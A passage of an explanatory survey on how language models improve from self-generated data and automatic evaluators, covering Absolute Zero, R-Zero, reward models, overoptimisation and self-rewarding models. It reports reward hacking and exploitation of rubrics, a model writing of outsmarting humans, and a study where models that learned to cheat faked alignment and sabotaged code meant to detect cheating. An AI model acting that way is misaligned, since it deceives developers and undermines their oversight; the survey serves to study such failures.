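The sizes of the ten advantages add up to 6 for both problems, so GRPO does not favour the easy problem the way the filter does. On the easy problem, GRPO makes its largest adjustment in response to the single mistake, which the filter would have thrown away.

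Training a model to lower the probability of wrong answers has its own risks. The logarithm of that probability can fall without limit, whereas the probability of a saved answer can rise only to one. The training also does not determine which other answers become more likely. Filtered fine-tuning, which only raises the probability of saved answers, is easier to run and harder to destabilise, but it makes less use of each attempt.

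### When the model writes the tasks

STaR and ReST-EM still need people to provide the questions and either answers or tests. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) removed both requirements in *Absolute Zero*, where one language model acts as both a *proposer* that writes tasks and a *solver* that attempts them. The researchers trace the idea to Schmidhuber's work in the early 2000s on an agent that invents questions for another agent to answer.

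All the tasks concern short Python programs. The proposer writes a program and an input, and a *code executor*, which is simply software that runs the program, finds the output. Hiding one of the three parts makes a puzzle:

- predict the output from the program and the input
- find an input that makes the program produce a given output
- write the program from some examples of inputs and outputs and a short description.

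The executor rejects programs that crash, use certain risky packages or give different outputs on two runs. It also checks the solver's answers. If the solver has to find an input, for example, the executor runs the program on the proposed input and accepts any input that gives the right output.

The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The proposer earns 1 − *s*, where *s* is the solver's success rate on the task, or 0 if the solver always succeeds or always fails. The proposer's reward is therefore highest for tasks that the solver rarely gets right, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring tasks of moderate difficulty. Both roles lose points for badly formatted responses. Reinforcement learning then uses both rewards to update the single set of weights that the two roles share, with a separate baseline for each combination of role and task type.

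The trained models never practised on the coding and mathematics tests used to measure their progress:

| Base model | Average score before | Average score after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Coder | 35.0 | 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 40.2 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 40.1 | 53.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 | 19.2 |

Most of the 7-billion-parameter Coder model's improvement was in mathematics, where its score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it had trained only on Python puzzles. Larger Coder models gained more.

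Training on self-written tasks came close to training on human-written ones, which is striking, but the evidence does not show that it worked better. Absolute Zero's headline claim is that a 7B Coder model trained without any human-written problems beat the best earlier model of its size by 1.8 points. However, the earlier model, which was trained on 57,000 human-curated mathematics examples, started from a different model, the plain Qwen2.5-7B. From that same starting point, Absolute Zero scored 46.8 and the earlier model 48.6. On Llama, training on human-curated problems also did slightly better, at 20.5 against 19.2.

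Training the proposer also added only 1.4 points. The plain 7B model scored 45.4 when the researchers trained only the solver and prompted the model to write tasks, compared with 46.8 for the full system. Showing the proposer examples of past tasks and asking for something different mattered more, as the score was 43.8 without them. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from a varied supply of checkable puzzles rather than from learning to write better ones. SEAL, covered in the section on meta-learning, trains a model more directly to write material that improves it.

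### R-Zero and majority answers

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) does without the code executor as well. It makes two copies of a base model, a challenger that writes mathematics questions and a solver that answers them, and trains each in turn with GRPO while the other stays fixed.

No program can work out the correct answer to an arbitrary question in words, so the solver answers each question several times and the most common answer becomes the label. The challenger's reward is

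1 − 2 · |*a* − ½|

where *a* is the share of attempts that agree with the most common answer. *Learning What to Practice* (2026), which builds on R-Zero, uses the same formula. The challenger earns most when the solver's answers are evenly divided between the most common answer and everything else. It gets nothing for a question in the wrong format, and loses points for writing many near-copies of one question, as measured by overlapping words.

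The two systems therefore reward quite different tasks:

| Share of the solver's attempts | Absolute Zero (share correct) | R-Zero (share agreeing) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 8 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 4 in 8 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 7 in 8 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 8 in 8 | 0 | 0 |

Before the solver trains, a filter removes questions on which agreement is too far from one half (*Questioning the Questions*, 2026). The solver then earns 1 for each answer that matches the majority and 0 otherwise. Medium difficulty is also a common target with human-written problems, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) describes several methods for finding such problems.

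The solver can improve because a majority vote can be more accurate than a single attempt. Suppose it gets a question right 40% of the time and its mistakes are spread over many different wrong answers. With enough attempts, the most common answer will almost certainly be the right one, and training on it can raise the success rate above 40%. AlphaZero's search similarly uses extra computation to produce a better target than the network's first guess. But if the solver makes the same mistake 50% of the time, the vote selects that mistake and training reinforces it. R-Zero has no outside check for this, and its filter is designed to choose questions on which the solver's answers are divided.

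Even so, the method improved Qwen3-4B-Base by 6.49 points on mathematics tests and 7.54 on tests of general reasoning. Huang and colleagues report that after three rounds, the larger Qwen3-8B-Base had gained 3.81 points on the general tests, and OctoThinker-3B, from another model family, had gained 3.65. The later section on models that get worse by training on their own output discusses whether such gains continue over more rounds.

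### What "zero data" leaves in place

Both projects describe their method as learning from "zero data". This is accurate for the reinforcement learning stage, where nobody supplies questions and answers. But unlike AlphaZero, which started with random weights, neither system started from nothing.

The largest human contribution that remains is the pretrained model, which has already learned from a vast amount of human writing and code. In Absolute Zero, the choice of base model had a large effect. The Coder version of Qwen2.5-7B began 3.6 points behind the plain version in mathematics and finished 0.7 points ahead, apparently because it was better at programming and so learned more from the puzzles.

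People also designed how the models practise. In Absolute Zero, the researchers chose Python, the three kinds of puzzle, the prompts, the rewards and the rules for rejecting programs. They supplied only one example task, a program that returns its input unchanged, and say the loop could have started without it. The proposer could change which puzzles the model practised on, but not how Python ran them. R-Zero leaves more of the scoring to the model, but its designers fixed the voting rule, the formula for the challenger's reward and the limits of the filter.

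Later systems keep the two roles but change where the score comes from. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains a proposer and a solver for questions that require searching for information, and relies on an external search environment. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge model to score the solver's answers. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) compares several versions of the solver and rewards questions on which they disagree. Systems labeled "zero data" can therefore receive very different amounts of outside information. A search engine provides a great deal of human knowledge and a code executor provides exact facts about what programs do, while a vote among a model's own answers provides neither.

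People still need to supervise the trained model even when they are less involved in making its data. While training Llama-3.1-8B, Zhao and colleagues saw the model write, in its reasoning about a puzzle, that the aim was to outsmart other machines and less intelligent humans. One such passage is weak evidence of any lasting tendency in the model, but nothing in the reward would have discouraged it.

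### A teacher with the same weights

The methods so far score each answer as a whole, whereas *on-policy self-distillation* provides a target for every token. It uses two copies of the same model, a student and a teacher, and gives the teacher information that the student doesn't get, usually a reference solution.

The student reads the problem and writes an attempt. The teacher does not write a solution of its own. At each point in the student's attempt, it reads the problem, the reference solution and what the student has written so far, and gives a probability for each possible next token. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. *VASPO* (2026) gives the quantity to be reduced as

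*L* = E[(1/*T*) · Σ_t *D*(*q_t* ‖ *p_t*)]

where *T* is the number of tokens in the attempt, *q_t* and *p_t* are the teacher's and student's probabilities for the next token, and *D* is a measure of the distance between them, such as the KL divergence. The gradient changes only the student. In the version that *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026) describes, the teacher is a frozen copy of the model as it was before training.

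Suppose the student must either add or subtract a term at some step in an equation, and gives "plus" a probability of 30% and "minus" 70%. The teacher, which can see the solution, gives "plus" 90% and "minus" 10%. The KL divergence is about 0.79, and it falls to about 0.23 if training moves the student to 60% and 40%. The teacher's probabilities show which step to change and in which direction, whereas a wrong final answer would show only that something in the attempt had failed.

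"On-policy" means the student and teacher are compared on text the student writes. STaR also gives the model extra information, as hints, and then hides it, but the model learns from text it wrote while it could see the hints. In on-policy training, the model learns what to do in situations it reaches without help, including those that follow from its own mistakes.

The information that makes the teacher better can come from a reference solution, whether a person or something else produced it, or from feedback on an attempt. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) notes that it can also come from a solution chosen by majority vote among the model's own answers, which needs no outside supervision. This last option has the same weakness as R-Zero, because a common mistake can win the vote.

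A teacher that already has the solution can also be a poor guide for a student that doesn't. *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) cites work in which the benefit of problem-specific information did not reliably transfer to a student without it, and other work in which the method made reasoning models less likely to check and correct themselves. This is plausible because a teacher with the solution has little need to check its work, so a student that copies its confidence learns to check less, even though it still needs to.

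### Learning from a stronger model is different

Ordinary *distillation* trains a student on the answers or probabilities of a separate teacher model, usually a more capable one. The training step can use the same filter and the same fine-tuning on correct answers as the methods above, but the student gains what the teacher learned from its own training, which is often much more expensive.

Singh and colleagues found that the small PaLM 2 model did better when fine-tuned on the large model's correct solutions than on its own. They think this was because the large model had solved more of the questions. A later section covers a more tightly controlled comparison that bears on whether either method gives a model new abilities.

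The boundary isn't always clear in practice. DeepSeek's pretraining data, for example, contained text generated by OpenAI's models. A report that a model improved by training on "synthetic data" is hard to interpret without knowing which model wrote the data. A small model can catch up by copying a large one, but the developers of the strongest model have no better model to copy, so their new information has to come from a checker, an experiment or a person.

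## What can judge a model's work in place of a person?

People can judge a model's answers, but only slowly. At one minute per answer, a person working eight hours every day would need 30 years to grade the 5.3 million answers that DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote during training. Training loops therefore rely on automatic evaluators, and what a model learns depends on the mistakes those evaluators make.

### What an evaluator's mistakes do to the data

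An evaluator can reject a correct answer or accept a wrong one. Suppose it accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. If 200 of 1,000 attempts are correct, it keeps 180 correct answers and 80 wrong ones, so 69% of the kept answers are correct. On harder problems, where only 20 of 1,000 attempts are correct, the same evaluator keeps 18 correct answers and 98 wrong ones, so only about 16% of the kept answers are correct.

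| Attempts that are correct | Kept answers that are correct, if the evaluator accepts 10% of wrong ones | Kept answers that are correct, if it accepts 1% of wrong ones |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 99% |
| 20% | 69% | 96% |
| 2% | 16% | 65% |

On hard problems, accepting wrong answers does more harm than rejecting correct ones. Accepting every correct answer instead of 90% of them would raise the 16% only to 17%.

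Training on such scores can still work. The kept answers are correct about eight times as often as the original attempts, and if the evaluator's mistakes are random, reinforcement learning still favors correct answers. With a success rate of *p*, the expected reward is 0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*) = 0.1 + 0.8*p*, which rises whenever *p* does. But real mistakes are rarely random. If an evaluator always accepts a certain kind of wrong answer, training makes that kind more common, as the next section discusses.

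### Proof checkers and program tests

A proof checker tests whether every step of a proof written in a formal language follows from the axioms and earlier results. Unless the checker has a bug, it never accepts an invalid proof. Chen and colleagues conclude that systems trained against a proof checker can run for any number of rounds without accepting a false improvement.

A proof checker cannot detect when a formal statement differs from what the mathematician meant. If someone writes contradictory assumptions by mistake, any conclusion follows from them, and the checker will correctly accept a worthless proof. The main difficulty is translating problems into the formal language, and most work outside mathematics and software cannot be translated this way.

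Program tests run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. They don't check other inputs, so a sorting function that deletes repeated items will pass if none of the test lists contains a repeat. Writing good tests takes skilled work. A model can write them, but Chen and colleagues cite a system whose designers found that model-written tests tended to have the same errors as the code they came with.

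### Matching the final answer

In mathematics, the usual evaluator compares a model's final answer with a known one. This takes almost no computation per attempt, but it only works for problems with a short known answer, so it can't grade a proof.

Simple matching rules reject correct answers written in an unexpected form. In one example from *PRIME* (2026), a benchmark for evaluators, a checker rejected "4pi" because the expected answer was "4π". *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) reports on a rule-based checker that judged 500 answers to mathematics problems. It rejected 52 correct answers, including 0.028672 where the expected answer was the equal fraction 448/15625, and accepted no wrong ones.

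Of 500 answers, a language model doing the same job rejected 81 correct ones and accepted 168 wrong ones. However many of the 500 were correct, its acceptance rate for correct answers was at most 1.06 times its rate for wrong ones, so its verdicts were almost useless. Other model judges do much better.

A matching answer can rest on unsound reasoning, as with STaR's filter. For example, cancelling the sixes in 16/64 gives the right answer, 1/4, by a meaningless method. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in the work of a model with 4 billion weights trained on final-answer rewards, and found six kinds of fault. One was the "miracle step", in which the right answer suddenly appears after a derivation that doesn't lead to it.

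The researchers made the model answer without reasoning to see where these answers came from. The correct answer was among its 64 top-ranked answers for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of those with other faults. They suspect the model memorised some answers during pretraining.

The researchers then gave stronger models 32 questions on which all the small model's correct answers had rested on faulty reasoning. GPT-5 reached the right answer by unsound reasoning in 4 of 29 cases and o4-mini in 12 of 25. These rates would probably be lower on ordinary questions, because the researchers chose these 32 for the small model's faulty reasoning.

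### Reward models

Many tasks have no known answer to check a model's work against. For example, no program can calculate whether a letter of condolence is tactful. People can still say which of two letters they prefer, and a reward model learns to predict those choices.

The standard method uses the Bradley–Terry model, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It gives each answer a score, *r*, and assumes that the probability of a person preferring answer *a* to answer *b* depends only on the difference between their scores:

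P(*a* preferred to *b*) = exp(*r*(*x*, *a*)) / [exp(*r*(*x*, *a*)) + exp(*r*(*x*, *b*))]

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to reduce −log P, averaged over the choices people made. If *a* leads by 1, −log P is 0.31 when the rater chose *a* and 1.31 when the rater chose *b*, so a wrong prediction produces a larger correction. If 73% of raters prefer *a*, the average is lowest when *a* leads by about 1.

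Only score differences between answers to the same prompt matter. Adding 5 to every score would leave all the probabilities unchanged, so a high score means only that raters would probably prefer the answer to the alternatives, and the answer may still be bad. GRPO is unaffected by such a shift because it subtracts the group's average score. A single score also can't represent the preferences of a group of raters who prefer *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a*, and it hides disagreement between people with different tastes.

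Most of the work in using a reward model comes at the start, when people compare thousands of pairs of answers. After that, scoring an answer takes a single pass through the network. The model misses whatever errors its raters missed, such as a false claim that sounds convincing.

### Scoring each step

An *outcome reward model* learns to predict whether a whole solution reaches the right answer. A *process reward model* scores each step, so it can show where a solution went wrong.

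*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compared the two at OpenAI. People labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 mathematics solutions as correct, incorrect or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. The process reward model learned to predict these labels and scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct. A solution with ten steps at 98% each would score 0.82. If one step were at 30% instead, the score would fall to 0.25.

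The researchers used the scores to choose one of up to 1,860 generated solutions to each problem, not to train the model that wrote them. The process reward model chose a solution with the right final answer on 78.2% of 500 competition problems. On more than 200 questions from newer exams in mathematics, physics and chemistry, it succeeded on 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote.

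The two reward models were trained on different data, so this comparison is unfair. Lightman and colleagues repeated it with smaller models trained on the same set of solutions, which the large process reward model labelled in place of people, and step scoring still did better.

These results did not settle how useful step scoring is for training. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites evidence that process reward models typically fail to generalise to harder mathematics, where they do worse than language models simply prompted to criticise each step. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained directly on step scores can exploit systematic errors in them.

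A program can check the steps in a model's work. In *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), each basic operation has declared input and output types, and a program checks that every step complies with them. Nobody has to label the steps, but a step can have the right types and still be wrong.

### Model judges and rubrics

A *judge* is a language model prompted or specially trained to evaluate answers. It can assess almost any text, but it has to read the answer and often writes out its own reasoning, so running it may take as much compute as running the model it judges.

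Chen and colleagues cite an influential study of chatbots in which model judges agreed with people about 80% of the time. The study also measured three biases:

- position bias, which favours an answer because of where it appears in the prompt
- verbosity bias, which favours longer answers
- self-enhancement bias, which favours the judge's own answers.

These biases vary between models and methods. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had models grade their own mathematics answers from 1 to 10, and the most common grade was 10 for every model. When the models compared two answers instead, they showed mild position bias, preferring the first answer 56% of the time on average.

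A *rubric* gives a judge an explicit list of what an answer should contain and which errors it should avoid. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) used one to grade proofs written in ordinary mathematical language. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound proof with small errors or gaps 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error 0. Mathematicians graded a sample of proofs, and reinforcement learning then trained a judge to match their scores.

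The judge could still earn the full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while inventing the flaws it listed. The researchers therefore trained another model to check whether the flaws were real, and based part of the judge's reward on the result. The average quality of the judge's analyses, as measured by the checking model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores remained as accurate as before. The gain in quality may be partly an artefact, because the judge had been trained to get high ratings from that same model.

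Thorough judging takes a lot of computation. For the hardest problems, DeepSeek's system wrote 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each proof, or 4,096 analyses in total, before it revised anything.

The rubric can also be the weak point, especially if a model wrote it. In *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested model-written rubrics for open-ended expert tasks, such as clinical reports. One model saw the rubric and wrote an answer that met as many criteria as possible while being as useless as possible. The same model also wrote an honest answer without seeing the rubric. The researchers classified nearly 99% of the question-rubric pairs as "hackable".

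The test was strict, because the honest answer had to win by at least 0.20 to pass, but the flaws were real. An answer can meet a criterion such as "mentions that…" by naming a topic without saying anything useful about it. About a third of the 12,147 exploits contained false statements that no criterion penalised, and another third relied on loose wording.

Better rubrics seem to help training. On medical tasks with rubrics written by physicians, a model with 27 billion weights gained 1.8 points from training on unrepaired rubrics and 14.2 points from the full method, which also improves the instructions for writing tasks. In a smaller model, the full method beat training on unrepaired rubrics by 10.9 points, and the adversarial test accounted for 2.7 of them.

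### Why judging can be easier than producing

Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but checking that 83 × 97 works takes one multiplication. Sudoku solutions and many proofs are also easier to check than to find, so a model might recognise a good answer that it seldom produces.

Song and colleagues measure this with the *generation–verification gap*:

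gap(*f*, *g*) = *J*(*f* filtered by *g*) − *J*(*f*)

Here *f* is the model that writes the answers, *g* is the model that checks them, and *J* is the share of answers that are correct. In the earlier example, filtering raised that share from 20% to 69%, a gap of 49 percentage points. With a starting share of 2%, the gap was about 14 points. When the two models are the same, the gap measures how much a model could gain by learning from its own judgments. If the gap is zero or negative, filtering gives the model nothing to learn from.

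The researchers wrote 128 answers per question with models from several families and had the models check them in different ways. The gap was close to zero in several cases:

- On trivia questions, even a model with 72 billion weights that answered 41% correctly had a gap below 1 percentage point. A model that doesn't know a fact has no easier way to check it.
- The smallest models had no positive gap on mathematics with nearly any checking method, even though they solved some of the problems.
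- On 4-by-4 Sudoku puzzles, only the largest models had a substantial gap. Filtering raised the accuracy of one from 8.8% to 25.8%, while models with 7 billion weights or fewer gained essentially nothing.

The Sudoku result shows that even when a task is much easier to check than to solve, the model still has to be able to check it.

The gap also shrank during repeated training. On school mathematics problems, it fell nearly to zero after two or three rounds, at about the same rate in models with 7 billion and 72 billion weights. Some of the first-round improvement came from the smaller models learning to put their answers in the required format during fine-tuning, rather than from checking. Comparing scores before and after training would therefore overstate how much their mathematics improved.

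When separate models wrote and checked answers, a stronger checker widened the gap, while a stronger writer narrowed it because its mistakes were harder to find. An evaluator that works at the start of training may therefore be too weak later. Combining checks can help. One small model gained 5.3 points from labelling its answers correct or incorrect, 2.8 from grading them out of ten, and 7.7 from keeping only answers that passed both checks.

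Song and colleagues mostly tested base models from 2024 or earlier, and more capable models may do better. The definition is still useful because it separates the quality of checking from everything else that changes during training.

### A model checking its own answers

The evaluator that requires the least extra computation, almost none, is the model's confidence, meaning the probability it assigns to its own answer. It is available for any task, but it can't expose a mistake that the model is sure about. Chen and colleagues cite work in which rewards based on confidence reinforced those mistakes. A majority vote requires several attempts per question and, as with R-Zero, fails when the model keeps making the same error.

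A model can also review its answer and try to correct it. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested this with no outside feedback. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, everyday knowledge | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
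| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, everyday knowledge | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| Llama-2, school mathematics | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |

When revising its own answers, GPT-3.5 changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. Earlier experiments had reported large gains from self-correction, but some had used the known answers to decide when the model should stop revising. This external signal prevents a model from replacing a correct answer with a wrong one.

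Debate between copies of a model was no substitute for a human judge. With nine responses per question, debate reached 83.0% accuracy on school mathematics, while a simple majority vote reached 88.2%. Debate did beat the 76.7% accuracy of a single answer, but the extra attempts could explain that gain.

In *The Mirror Loop*, DeVilling (2025) asked three small models to keep improving their answers to arithmetic, coding, explanation and reflection tasks, in 144 sequences of ten rounds each. Without outside checks, the amount of text that changed per round fell by 55% between the early and late rounds. In sequences that received one outside check in the third round, the amount of change rose by 28% after the check.

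Chen and colleagues treat this as a direct measurement of how little a model gains from its own criticism, but the main measure counts changes in wording, not correctness. A model that had found the right answer would also stop rewriting it. Accuracy is more relevant, and on arithmetic and coding it stayed level or fell slightly without outside checks.

These experiments tested models that had received no special training in judging their own work. DeepSeekMath-V2 shows that such training can help. Its proof-writing model tended to call its own proofs correct even when the separate judge easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues then based 24% of the reward on how accurately the model assessed its proof and 76% on the proof itself. After this training, repeated self-review improved the model's proofs on difficult olympiad problems, according to the judge.

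Human experts confirmed that the finished system, which combined self-checking with a large search, solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. So the 2023 title no longer holds for reasoning models in general. But DeepSeek's model learned to assess its own work by the standard of a judge trained on mathematicians' scores.

### How Chen and colleagues rank evaluators

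Chen and colleagues place evaluators in four levels, from most to least reliable:

1. formal verifiers, such as proof checkers
2. execution feedback, such as program tests
3. learned judges, including reward models
4. a model's own signals, such as confidence and agreement between its answers.

They find that systems with evaluators nearer the top tend to show stronger self-improvement, which they call "a qualitative pattern we observe throughout the corpus, not a measured law". The caution is justified because they did not compare evaluators on the same tasks, and formal proof and programming may also suit self-improvement for other reasons, such as the large amount of code in base models' pretraining data. A careful judge can also be more useful than a poor set of tests.

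The more reliable evaluators also cover fewer tasks. A proof checker can't assess a medical report, while a model can state its confidence in any answer. The ranking, like the rest of the survey's scheme, also doesn't address whether the objective is worth pursuing. A proof checker will accept a valid proof of a theorem that nobody needs, so it can't help choose research directions, which a later section discusses.

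## What goes wrong when a model is trained hard against its evaluator?

Every evaluator in the previous section except a sound proof checker sometimes gives a bad answer a high score, and training tends to find those answers. This happens even if the model has no intention to cheat, because it produces many different answers and the update rule makes the highest-scoring ones more likely.

### Why optimisation finds an evaluator's errors

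The simplest case is *best-of-n* selection, in which a model writes *n* answers and the evaluator picks the one with the highest score. Suppose each score is the answer's true quality plus a random error, both with a standard deviation of 1. Half of the apparent gain from selection then comes from the error. The highest-scoring of 16 answers will score about 2.5 above the average, but its true quality will be only about 1.25 above. For 1,000 answers, the figures are about 4.6 and 2.3.

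*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule for random error of this kind. The real share of the gain in score is Var(quality)/(Var(quality) + Var(error)). Under this rule, more selection still improves quality, but by less than the scores rise. In the paper's experiments, true quality eventually fell, so such error can't be the whole explanation.

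A rare but large error can produce such a fall. Suppose an evaluator measures quality perfectly except for one answer in every 1,000, which is of average quality but gets the highest possible score:

| Answers to choose from | Chance of choosing the overrated answer | Average true quality of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.74 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.19 |
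| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 0.00 |

The average score rises with every row of this table. A person who checked 100 random answers would have a 90% chance of seeing none of the faulty kind. An evaluator can therefore look excellent in a test and still fail under heavy selection.

Reinforcement learning has the same effect on the policy. In the earlier formula for the best policy, with exp(1/β) = 1,000, each extra point of reward multiplies an answer's relative weight by 1,000. Suppose the base model writes a correct answer, worth 1 point, 10% of the time, and a worthless answer, which the evaluator wrongly gives 2 points, 0.01% of the time. Under the best policy, each would make up about half of the output.

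If rewards can only be 0 or 1, no output can score higher than a correct answer, but a model can still learn to exploit the check on hard problems. If the base model finds a correct answer 0.1% of the time and a trick that passes the check 1% of the time, the best policy uses the trick on 83% of attempts and answers correctly on 8%. The measured success rate would be about 92%, because the check accepts both.

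### The overoptimisation curves

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, set out to measure how quickly this happens with reward models. Asking people to rate enough answers would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights instead. This "gold" model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, to predict its choices. They then optimised a language model against one of the smaller models, using the gold model's scores as the measure of true quality.

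They measured the amount of optimisation as *d*, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. For best-of-n selection, the gold score followed

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)

where α and β depend on the reward model. This β is not the KL penalty of the earlier sections. True quality peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, it reaches 1.6 at *d* = 2, peaks at 2.5 at *d* = 5, and is back to zero at *d* = 10.

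These coefficients are only illustrative. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so reaching *d* = 5 would take about 200 billion answers per question. Gao and colleagues went up to 60,000 answers, or a *d* of about 3.2. If β were 0.2 instead, quality would peak after about 1,400 answers, within the range they tested, but the peak would be half as high.

For reinforcement learning the curve was

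*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*)

with different values of α and β. Here quality returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. The formula fails very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise, but elsewhere it fitted well. The best-of-n formula also passed a stricter test. The researchers chose it after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

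Larger reward models and more comparison data gave higher peaks. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were hardly better than chance. A larger policy started from a higher level and gained less. However, it peaked at almost the same *d* as a smaller one and exploited the reward model to about the same extent. That is mildly reassuring, but the comparison covered only two policy sizes, 1.2 and 6 billion weights.

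The KL penalty raised the policy's score from the reward model at a given *d* but did not improve its true quality, so the penalty worked like stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their settings.

Dropping the separate reward model does not avoid the problem. *Direct alignment* methods train a policy directly on people's choices between pairs of answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which used GPT-4's preferences as the measure of true quality, found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fitted these methods, with about half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

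It is hard to know when to stop training, because the training score keeps rising after true quality has peaked. To find that peak, developers need a second measure that is not used in training, such as people's ratings of a sample of answers.

### When a model learns to cheat

The curves show a gradual loss of quality. A model that works as an agent, running code and using tools, can also interfere with the test, for example by making a check report success without doing the task. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, a study of what else a model learns when it learns to do this.

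Researchers started with a pretrained model and told it about ways to cheat, either through additional training documents or in the prompt. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training, chosen because cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with users with malicious aims, and pretend to share its developers' aims, although no one had rewarded these behaviors. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

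One explanation is that a model learns something about its own character from what training rewards. In ordinary text, people who cheat on a task often behave badly in other ways, so a model that learns to cheat may pick up the other bad behaviour too. A surprising remedy, called *inoculation prompting*, fits this explanation. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%.

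Preventing the cheating in the first place and using more varied safety training also worked. After standard safety training on chat-style prompts, the model behaved well in conversations but continued to misbehave as an agent. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues more generally that common remedies can leave misbehaviour that appears only when the context contains particular triggers. A developer who tests only without those triggers would conclude that the remedy had worked.

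The study shows that a faulty evaluator can cause damage beyond a few wrong answers on the task it scores. It doesn't establish how often this happens in normal development, because the researchers gave the model knowledge of how to cheat and chose tasks that allowed it.

### A model that rewards itself

All the evaluators discussed so far stayed fixed while the model changed. If a model became a better judge as its other skills improved, the evaluator might improve with it.

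*Self-Rewarding Language Models*, a 2024 paper by Yuan, Pang and colleagues at Meta, tested the most direct version of this idea. They fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on a few thousand human examples of good answers and of how to grade answers. In each later round, the model wrote several answers to each prompt and scored each answer out of five. They then used a direct alignment method to train the model to prefer the best answer to the worst. The updated model wrote and graded the answers for the next round.

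After two such rounds, the model's answers beat those of GPT-4 Turbo in 20.4% of comparisons, up from 9.9%. The grades it gave also agreed with held-out human rankings slightly more often, 81.7% of the time instead of 78.7%. But the average answer grew from about 1,100 characters to about 2,550. GPT-4 judged the comparisons, and model judges tend to favour longer answers, so part of the gain in win rate may be due to length.

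The initial human examples were the only human data used in training. People's rankings measured the judge's quality afterwards, but nothing in the training loop would have corrected the judge if it had become worse. Two rounds are also too few to show whether it would keep improving.

### The Red Queen Gödel Machine

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets the evaluator change only when the change improves its performance on a fixed set of labelled examples. The name combines Schmidhuber's Gödel machine with biology's Red Queen hypothesis, which holds that species must keep adapting because their competitors do. Like the Darwin Gödel Machine (described in a later section), the system edits scaffolds but not the models' weights.

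The search keeps an archive of code folders. Each contains an agent for a task, such as writing scientific papers, and an evaluator, such as a reviewer of papers. An agent edits copies of promising folders, including the instructions of both. Between checkpoints the search works as follows:

1. One evaluator stays frozen and scores the work of every task agent.
2. Newly edited evaluators judge examples with known labels, such as papers that real conferences accepted or rejected.
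3. At the checkpoint, a new evaluator replaces the frozen one only if it has a higher score on those examples.
4. The system deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator, so that it doesn't mix two standards.

The replacement score is a deliberately cautious estimate of the evaluator's accuracy, set at the 5th percentile of a probability distribution for that accuracy. An evaluator that judges 9 of 10 examples correctly gets about 64%, while one that judges 90 of 100 correctly gets about 84%. This makes it harder for an evaluator to win by luck on a few examples.

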